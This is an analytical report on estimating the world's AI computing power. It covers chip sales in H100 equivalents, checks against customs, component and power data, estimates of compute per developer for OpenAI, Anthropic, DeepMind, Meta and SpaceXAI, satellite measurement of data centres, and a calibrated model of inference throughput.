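Nvidia sold 47% of the chips that quarter but 61% of the computing power, while Google's share was 25% of the chips and 13% of the computing power.

By this conversion, the H20 cost about $82,000 per H100e, while an H100 cost $28,200. The comparison overstates how bad a purchase the H20 was, because Chinese buyers could not legally get a faster chip from Nvidia and H100e leaves out memory. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

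### Weaker evidence for other designers

Google designs its TPUs for its own data centres, and its supplier Broadcom has them manufactured. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. About 65 to 70% of this came from custom chips, and subtracting Meta's purchases leaves $7 to 7.5 billion in spending by Google. Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU model costs to make and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

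Estimates of Google's computing power depend more on how its spending is divided among TPU models than on the total. In January 2026, on expert advice, Epoch AI adjusted Broadcom's margins and assumed that Google had switched to new models faster. Its estimates rose by 5% for the number of TPUs, 3% for their total cost and 36% for their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a v5e cost Google about $13,600 per H100e and a v6e $4,400. Attributing a dollar of spending to the v6e instead of the v5e therefore roughly triples the computing power it bought.

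The main difficulty in counting AMD's AI chips is that the company combines them with ordinary server processors in its accounts. For 2024, AMD did disclose a separate total of more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue.

Amazon also designs chips for its own data centres, but there is no equivalent of Broadcom's revenue from which to estimate their number. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that two large data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips and put the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate by 44%.

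The count at the two sites, based on satellite images and statements from Amazon, was roughly right. The error came from the guess about how many chips were elsewhere, and the true number fell outside the stated range. A simulation would not have helped, because it can only carry through the uncertainty the analyst puts in. The error was about 0.7 million H100e, or 5% of the world total of roughly 15 million that Epoch AI first published.

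Huawei's Ascend chips are harder still, because Epoch AI has neither a usable revenue figure nor a count from the company. It has to choose between other analysts' estimates, which for 2025 were far apart:

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | At most 150,000 |
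| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because the analysis behind it is much more detailed, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. This interval excludes Bernstein's estimate, so it mostly reflects how much Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis. In the table, Epoch AI calls its intervals for the number of Huawei chips "relatively unprincipled". The evidence is better for Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, because it publishes the number of chips it sells.

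### From chips sold to chips running

A chip that a designer has sold may still be in a warehouse or on its way to a server factory. Nvidia may record the revenue before the chip reaches the company that will run it, for example when Nvidia sells to a server maker. Installation takes more time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from a chip. By the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

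Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how much the delay between a chip's sale and its first use affects estimates of how many chips are running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, only those sold by the end of September were running by then, or about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were running.

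The effect is large because the stock grows so fast. If it grows by a factor g per year and the lag is L months, the share of sold chips that are running is

$$\text{share running} = g^{-L/12}$$

The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so the formula gives 76% (15 million) for a three-month lag and 58% (12 million) for a six-month lag. At the more recent growth rate of 2.6x a year, the shares would be 79% and 62%.

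A constant lag lowers the running stock but doesn't change its growth rate. If the lag shortens, the running stock grows faster than sales. For example, if the lag had fallen from three months to one across the whole industry during 2025, running capacity would have grown 3.6x instead of 3x. CoreWeave's experience may not be typical, though.

Chip retirement has had much less effect so far. Epoch AI ignores it, although it expects chips to last about three to six years. The 2022 and 2023 rows in the January table add up to 1.6 million H100e. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million would have fallen by only 8%. Retirement will matter more if growth slows. With a chip lifetime of four years, 2% of all the computing power ever sold is past its lifetime when growth is 2.6x a year, compared with 20% at 1.5x a year.

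Epoch AI doesn't count some AI chips, which lowers its total. These include Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, Intel's Gaudi chips, and chips from smaller companies such as Cerebras. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models that are far slower than an H100. Based on fairly limited research, Epoch AI thinks the missing designs together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Its total also leaves out consumer graphics cards, some of which people use for AI.

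### Checking the count

Customs records don't depend on what chip designers tell investors, and they show where the chips went. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. Epoch finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

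Sales figures alone suggest a lower share for China. In Epoch AI's sales data, Chinese chips and the Nvidia models made for China add up to about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2025, or between 5 and 6% of the world total. The explorer covers a longer period, so the difference does not measure smuggling. Customs records can sometimes show where ordinary H100s ended up, which sales data can't. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatches can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country.

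Customs records also have gaps. In 2023, the United States recorded only $40 billion of chip imports of all kinds, out of about $800 billion of chip exports worldwide. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that this is far less than the country must take in, given how many of the world's chips it uses. The rest presumably arrive inside finished products. An analyst tracking AI chips therefore has to track servers, some of which contain no AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) publishes a monthly series of AI-related imports worldwide, but the series is in dollars, so converting it to a number of chips requires price data.

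Component supply can show that a count is too high. An AI chip needs silicon cut from an advanced wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and advanced packaging to join them. A few companies make these parts, and their output limits how many chips can exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component the leading designers use. The figures refer to the quarter in which factories use the components, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, and the finished chips are sold well after that.

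Amazon's case shows how valuable this kind of evidence can be. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used packaging supply to forecast that Amazon would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, or 1.4 million if it made no Trainium3 chips. In January 2026, You and colleagues thought the forecast looked too low. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI described the forecast as quite consistent with the true total.

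Checking a chip count against component supply requires knowing the mix of models. The 791,332 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 needed 63 million gigabytes of memory if all were H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, or 112 million if all were H200s, with 141 gigabytes each. Nvidia has never published the split. Spare components are also weak evidence of an undercount, because a manufacturer might have them in storage, so component supply is much better for detecting overcounts.

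Power figures can check a chip count only if they are obtained independently of it. Epoch AI calculates total power by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, so any error in the count carries over to the total. For the third quarter of 2024, this gives about 1.1 gigawatts, excluding Amazon's older chips, which have no power rating in the table. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so that quarter's chips needed about 2.1 gigawatts of new capacity. If grid connections and company announcements showed far less than this in the following months, either the count would be too high or many chips would be waiting for electricity. Power figures also can't be used to tell which chips a data centre contains, and newer chips do more computation per watt.

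Counting chips site by site gives a minimum for the world total. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimated that its survey of 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI computing power. That percentage depends on an estimate of the world total, so it can't confirm that estimate. Coverage is worst where companies and governments are secretive. The Federal Reserve, which uses the same kind of data, treats its figures for China as lower bounds.

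### The latest totals

More than half of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. The number of physical chips sold was also about 20 million, because the slower and faster chips averaged out to about one H100 each. At the latest growth rate of 2.6x a year, the total of 16 million H100e in September 2025 would grow to about 40 million by autumn 2026. This is a rough extrapolation, and if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, only about 80% of that total would be running.

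Nvidia has sold over 60% of the total. Its share of new sales hardly changed between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, but the order of its rivals did:

| Share of H100e sold | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61% | 61% |
| Google | 13% | 20% |
| AMD | 12% | 5% |
| Amazon | 10% | 10% |
| Huawei | 3% | 3% |

These shares come from the January 2026 table, which still has the old figures for Amazon. With the corrected number of Trainium2 chips, Amazon's share in the third quarter of 2025 falls to about 6%, and Nvidia's rises to about 64%. Epoch AI fitted both its older doubling time of 7 months and its newer one of 9 months to quarterly sales like these, although it described the older one as growth in total capacity.

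Google's share may have risen again since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips are also faster. Multiplying the new number of chips by the old average speed would have given 1.65 million H100e.

We can also partly infer which chips Broadcom shipped from the average TPU, which rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. A v6e counts as 0.9 and its successor, the v7, as 2.3, so the earlier average fits a mixture of mostly v7 chips with some older ones. The later average is higher than v7 chips alone would give. The difference may be due to rounding, but CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of an even newer model, the TPU 8i, in its third fiscal quarter.

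The revenue method gives a plausible price for these chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for that fiscal quarter was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom chips still made up 65 to 70% of that revenue, and Google accounted for 78% of those, as HSBC analysts had forecast for 2026, Google spent $8.5 to 9.1 billion. For 800,000 chips, that works out to $10,600 to $11,400 each, within Epoch AI's range of $9,800 to $14,700 for a v7.

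Nvidia's mix of chips is also about to change. The company has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

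## Finding out who uses the chips and for what

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the company that uses it. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, with about 230,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent in computing power to about 280,000 H100s. Its AI developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), used them until SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site to Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, although Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but each lab gets only part of its parent's supply.

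Ownership data can't show how much compute a developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five developers, based on power figures, cloud bills, company filings and known data centres.

### From OpenAI's power to its chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

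Converting power to chips requires the number of watts each chip accounts for, including its share of the server and network around it. Epoch AI takes the power of a common server, divides it by the number of chips inside, and adds 14% for other computing equipment:

| Chip | Server power per chip | With other equipment | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 0.315 | 340 |
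| H100/H200 (Hopper) | 1,275 W | 1,454 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,211 |

OpenAI hasn't said which chips it rents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched Nvidia's sales outside China, after a delay for installation, and that older chips stayed in use because cloud contracts run for several years. A simplified version of the calculation comes close to the published results:

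| Period | Power added | Chips assumed | H100e added | Running total | Epoch AI's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2023 | 200 MW | Half A100, half Hopper | 103,000 | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | Hopper | 275,000 | 378,000 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | One third Hopper, two thirds Blackwell | 1,347,000 | 1,725,000 | 1,743,000 |

The shares are measured by power. The 2025 shares follow roughly from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell chip at the end of the year. The even split for 2023 is just the split that reproduces the published figure.

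The estimate of OpenAI's total compute depends heavily on the chip mix. The total would be 1.27 million H100e if all the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Hopper, and 1.95 million if they were all Blackwell. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer installation delay means fewer of them in OpenAI's fleet a year later. Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.

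OpenAI also didn't say whether its figures cover only the power used by computing equipment, known as IT power, or that of the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on IT power, which the industry usually quotes. If the figures are for whole facilities, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

Rounding hardly affects the 1.9 gigawatts, but the 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. OpenAI's power capacity may therefore have grown anywhere from 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024, compared with 3x from the rounded figures. For the end of 2025, all these uncertainties together give a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

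### Checking against the cloud bill

Cloud spending provides another estimate:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{spending rate per year}}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8760}$$

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The formula uses the spending rate at the end of the year, not the annual total. If spending grew steadily, that rate was about $25 billion a year at the end of 2025. At $1.75 per H100e-hour, this would pay for 1.64 million H100e, the median of Epoch AI's spending model. At the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for long contracts in August 2025, it would pay for 1.8 to 2.2 million.

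The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The spending model gives 506,000 H100e and the power model 384,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2x in 2025 according to the spending model and about 4.5x according to the power model, so its growth is less certain than its size at the end of 2025. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI published the power figures itself, and because the spending model relies on guesses about both the price and how spending rose within each year.

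Press reports of cloud bills have proved accurate in at least one case. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The company's IPO filing later gave $8.95 billion for the half-year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But the filing gives no capacity in gigawatts or breakdown by chip type, so converting the bill to H100e still requires guessing the price.

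### Five developers at the end of 2025

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | Google's fleet and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
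| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | Meta's fleet and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.3 | Known chips at two sites |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, less than half of the world's running chips. OpenAI and DeepMind could easily be in the opposite order. (For SpaceXAI, the launch announcement gave 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000.)

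SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because the company has stated how many chips it has at its two Colossus sites. The main doubt is whether part of a second group of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 was already running on 31 December.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate that capacity, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error than it does with OpenAI's figures about itself. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwells, and this gives an average of 865 H100e per megawatt.

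Anthropic's cloud bill points to a lower figure. The bill was $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much power as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and its chips are probably cheaper, which could explain the gap. Known sites give only a rough minimum, because Anthropic also rents many other chips from Amazon and Google. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents, and a site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had about 200,000.

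For DeepMind, the size of Google's fleet is much less of a problem than DeepMind's share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, without saying whether she meant chips, power or money. The cloud half also includes some DeepMind work, since Google serves its Gemini models to businesses through it. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

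$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

Multiplying that share by the running fleet gives DeepMind about 1.6 million H100e. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 67%, which alone would put DeepMind between 1.1 and 2.3 million. The available evidence doesn't narrow this range much. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took 40% of all Google's compute. If half goes to cloud customers, that leaves only 10% for everything else Google does with AI, including consumer chatbots and advertising, so one of the two figures is probably wrong or measures something different.

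It is also hard to estimate how many of Meta's chips its AI lab uses. Meta uses many for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and doesn't disclose how many. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this included spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the AI lab uses 33 to 80% of Meta's running chips and describes this range as rough. Part of the evidence for it is a podcast in which analysts remarked that recommenders took 50 to 60%.

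### Inference on a partner's cloud

OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Until 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from this service and didn't pay for the chips. Since April 2026 it has received none of the revenue. OpenAI can't move these chips to research, so counting them would do little to show how fast it can develop new models. In Epoch AI's high estimate, including these chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

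Anthropic's total does include such chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic and also resell its Claude models. But Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and records all the revenue as its own. Epoch AI estimates that those sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

The two totals therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Without the resold service, Anthropic would have about 1.07 million H100e, or 61% of OpenAI's total instead of 68%. To compare how much people use each company's models, one would instead add Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total, which could raise it to 2.2 million H100e.

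### Measuring a data centre from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and most large AI data centres remove it with equipment that satellites can see. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. It recognises an AI data centre by its rows of cooling units and backup generators and by the electrical substation nearby. It then counts the cooling units and their fans, measures them, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. The power of the computing equipment is

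$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The estimated cooling capacity of one building at a Google site in Omaha was 210.5 megawatts, based on its seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 megawatts, within 1% of the estimate.

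Permits can also show what a company plans to build. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their power. Backup power used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest data centres increasingly install much less of it.

To convert a site's power to H100e, Epoch AI uses the number and type of chips if the company has disclosed them. Otherwise it assumes that the site contains the chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

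The power estimates are usually good but can be far off. When Epoch AI checked the cooling model against better evidence, the estimates were 77 to 118% of the reference values. It had tuned the model on some of the same data, however, so errors at new sites may be larger. Its analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. For the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

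Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Small sites are also easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers a little under half of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%.

Satellite images can't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. In the downloadable data, rows for earlier dates can also list the current user instead of the user at the time. For example, the data lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in 2024, when xAI was using it.

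Since August 2024, the record for the largest single site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI:

| Date | Record site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
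| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |

The record rose 9.5x in 21.5 months from the first row to the last, or a doubling every 6.6 months. The trend depends on only nine records at five sites, so one undiscovered site or a delay of a few months could shift it. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

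The same dataset switches to projections from June 2026 onward, which a reader could easily mistake for observations. One projection was that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July. That seems to have been about right, since Epoch AI later estimated the combined total for the two Colossus sites at 1.4 million.

### Research, final runs and inference

A developer can use the same chips for research one day and for customers the next, so satellite images and power figures say nothing about the split. The evidence comes from spending:

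| Company and period | Finding | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Compute split about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference | Estimate from reported spending |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% of compute spending went to serving paying customers | Calculated from the company's filing |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending | Estimate on both sides of the ratio |
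| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | R&D spending disclosed, cost of runs estimated |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | R&D spending disclosed, cost of runs estimated |

OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction, toward R&D. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% ($2.38 billion) a year later. Free access took up to another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which is inference, so the share for developing new models was probably lower. Anthropic says that customers wanted more compute than it had, so with more chips it might have spent a larger share on serving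 them.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that this was true of all three companies they studied. Final training runs produce the models that a company releases. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed R&D compute spending of $141 million and $216 million when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, converted it to dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices, and matched it to spending from a quarter earlier.

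The general finding is fairly secure, but the individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the experiments for Hailuo from the total. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, and there is no comparable estimate for any leading developer since reasoning training became a large part of the work.

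The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, since jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If final runs took 10% of the spending and ran at 40% utilisation, while everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

If companies spend most of their money finding out what works, a competitor that can learn this from others should be able to build a similar model for much less, and should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai, which also trails the leaders, has a share close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

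## Working out how many tokens the chips can produce

Companies seldom disclose how many tokens their chips produce, but an analyst can calculate how many the chips could produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) made this calculation in May for the newest Nvidia chips then in use, assuming that every chip ran the same language model. The result depends on how fast the chips calculate and move data, and on how long the requests are.

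### Reading the input and writing the output

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens at once. It stores some intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache, for attention to use later. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chips can't work on the whole answer in parallel. For every token, they must read the model's parameters from memory again, along with the cache for that request.

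Epoch AI estimates the time for each stage with one rule:

$$t = \max\{t_{\text{compute}},\ t_{\text{data}}\}$$

The chips can load the parameters for one layer while they calculate the previous one, so the slower process determines the total time. Often one takes so much longer than the other that adding the two times would give nearly the same result.

The example model is Kimi K2.6, which was the most capable openly available model on Epoch AI's index at the time. It is a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 500 gigabytes. The hardware is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected chips with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 4 bits and a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second.

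The rack takes 500 GB / (576 TB/s) = 0.87 ms to read all the parameters once. The arithmetic for one token takes only 2 × (3.2 × 10^10) / (7.2 × 10^17) seconds, or 0.000089 ms. The rack therefore has to process about 9,800 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units from sitting idle while the parameters load. In prefill, a single request with 8,000 input tokens is almost enough. In decode, each user provides one token at a time, so it would take about 9,800 users. This is why arithmetic usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode. Mixtures of experts raise the number of tokens needed, because the rack has to load many parameters that any given token doesn't use. If every token used all of Kimi K2.6's parameters, about 310 tokens would be enough.

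### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI's main example is a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, slightly longer than the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. B, the batch size, is the number of users the rack serves at once. The times for a whole batch, in milliseconds, are:

| Stage | Epoch AI's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, arithmetic | 1B | 0.71B for parameters, so about 0.3B for attention |
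| Prefill, data | 0.9 + 0.0005B | 0.87 + 0.0005B |
| Decode, arithmetic | 0.3B, later 0.5B | 0.2B to 0.4B |
| Decode, data | 868 + 0.5B | 868 + 0.52B |

Epoch AI's prefill figures are easy to reproduce. The parameter arithmetic takes 0.000089 ms per token, or 0.71 ms for each user's 8,000 tokens, and attention makes up the rest of the 1 ms total. At 35 kilobytes per token, the cache for 8,000 tokens is 280 megabytes, which takes almost no time to write.

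Decode has 1,000 steps, and reading the parameters at each one takes 868 ms in total. At each step, the rack also has to read every user's cache. The average context during decode is 8,500 tokens, so the cache averages 298 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times takes 0.52 ms per user. Epoch AI uses a slightly smaller cache, which also rounds to 0.5. (It also gives the average context as half the sum of input and output, which would be 4,500, but then uses the correct 8,500.)

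The difference between the two published figures for decode arithmetic matters more. Epoch AI first gives 0.3B ms "for each decoding step", which must mean all 1,000 steps, and later uses 0.5B. Arithmetic on the parameters takes 0.09 ms per user. Attention takes about four times as much arithmetic per token as in prefill, because Kimi K2.6 keeps its cache in a compressed form and calculates directly with the compressed numbers. The compression is still worthwhile because it saves bandwidth, which is scarcer than arithmetic. Scaling up the attention time from prefill and adding the time for the parameters gives 0.2 to 0.4 ms per user, so 0.3 is probably right, and the 0.5 may have come from the row for data.

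If the rack finished prefill before it started decode, a batch of 869 users would take 869 ms for the first stage and 1,303 ms for the second. It would produce 869,000 tokens in 2,172 ms, or 400,000 per second. But the memory would have little to do during prefill, and the arithmetic units would be mostly idle during decode. With a technique known as chunked prefill, the rack uses that idle arithmetic to process pieces of the next batch's input. The time per batch is then whichever is longer, all of the arithmetic or all of the data movement:

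$$t = \max\{1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B\}\ \text{ms}$$

The two are equal at B = 869, which is Epoch AI's crossover of about 870 users. With 0.3 for decode arithmetic, the 1.5 becomes 1.3 and the crossover moves to 1,086. The table uses 0.3, with the results for 0.5 in brackets where they differ:

| Users | Time per batch, ms | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
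| 10 | 874 | 11,000 | 1,144 |
| 100 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 1,086 | 1,412 (1,629) | 769,000 (667,000) | 708 (614) |
| 2,000 | 2,600 (3,000) | 769,000 (667,000) | 385 (333) |

Going from 10 users to 100 costs each of them 5% of their speed and makes the rack almost ten times as productive, because all of them share the reading of the parameters. Beyond the crossover, extra users only make everyone slower. (With fewer than about 100 users, the rack doesn't need to load every expert, so the first row is somewhat too pessimistic.)

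Speculative decoding also reduces data movement. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Each correct prediction avoids a separate pass through the main model, and so avoids reading its parameters again. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a fixed batch size but raises total throughput only 1.6 to 2x, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

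The simple model gives a similar gain if the stages run one after the other. For 869 users, decode time falls from 1,303 to 434 ms and the time for the whole batch from 2,172 to 1,303 ms, a gain of 1.7x. Overlapping the stages saves just as much, and using both techniques adds little at this batch size because the arithmetic alone takes 1,130 to 1,304 ms. Speculative decoding is more useful for smaller batches. It lowers the crossover to between 220 and 260 users, so the rack can reach its maximum output while answering each user much faster.

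Including all of this, Epoch AI estimates the rack's throughput at 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. Both are below the maximum in the table, probably because checking wrong guesses wastes arithmetic and because attention overlaps less than the simple formula implies.

### Calibration against real systems

The theoretical figures assume perfect hardware and software. To correct them, Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis' benchmark InferenceX. It took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture as K2.6, and compared the measured times for the first token and for each later one with the model's predictions. It then found the three corrections that gave the best fit:

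- Arithmetic runs at 65% of its peak speed.
- Data moves at 30% of peak bandwidth. This figure also absorbs the time chips spend sending data to each other.
- Every decoding step takes an extra 5 ms, whatever the batch size.

The runs varied enough in batch size and bottleneck to separate these effects, at least roughly. The fixed delay matters most when there are few users and arithmetic when there are many.

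The corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The lower estimate is close to 65% of the theoretical figure, so arithmetic speed is almost the only limit and the poor bandwidth efficiency hardly matters. This requires very large batches. Epoch AI requires at least 35 tokens per second for each user, and a simplified version of its calibrated model reaches 400,000 tokens per second with about 12,000 requests in progress on one rack.

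The largest calibration runs used systems much smaller than a full rack. The uncorrected theory overestimated measured performance by 5x on average, but by less at high throughput. The small correction to the headline figure relies on that trend continuing.

In a later snapshot, from July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gave 255 output tokens per second for each B200 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the same request length and 75 tokens per second for each user. Epoch AI's 400,000 tokens per second works out to about 5,600 per chip, 22 times as many. The comparison is unfair because DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and the B200s weren't in a 72-chip rack, for which there was no result at that speed. The measured service was also faster for each user, but this explains little of the gap, since going from 35 to 75 tokens per second per user lowers throughput by only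 about 7% in the simplified model. The 400,000 figure is best treated as optimistic until someone publishes a measurement on a full rack at this scale.

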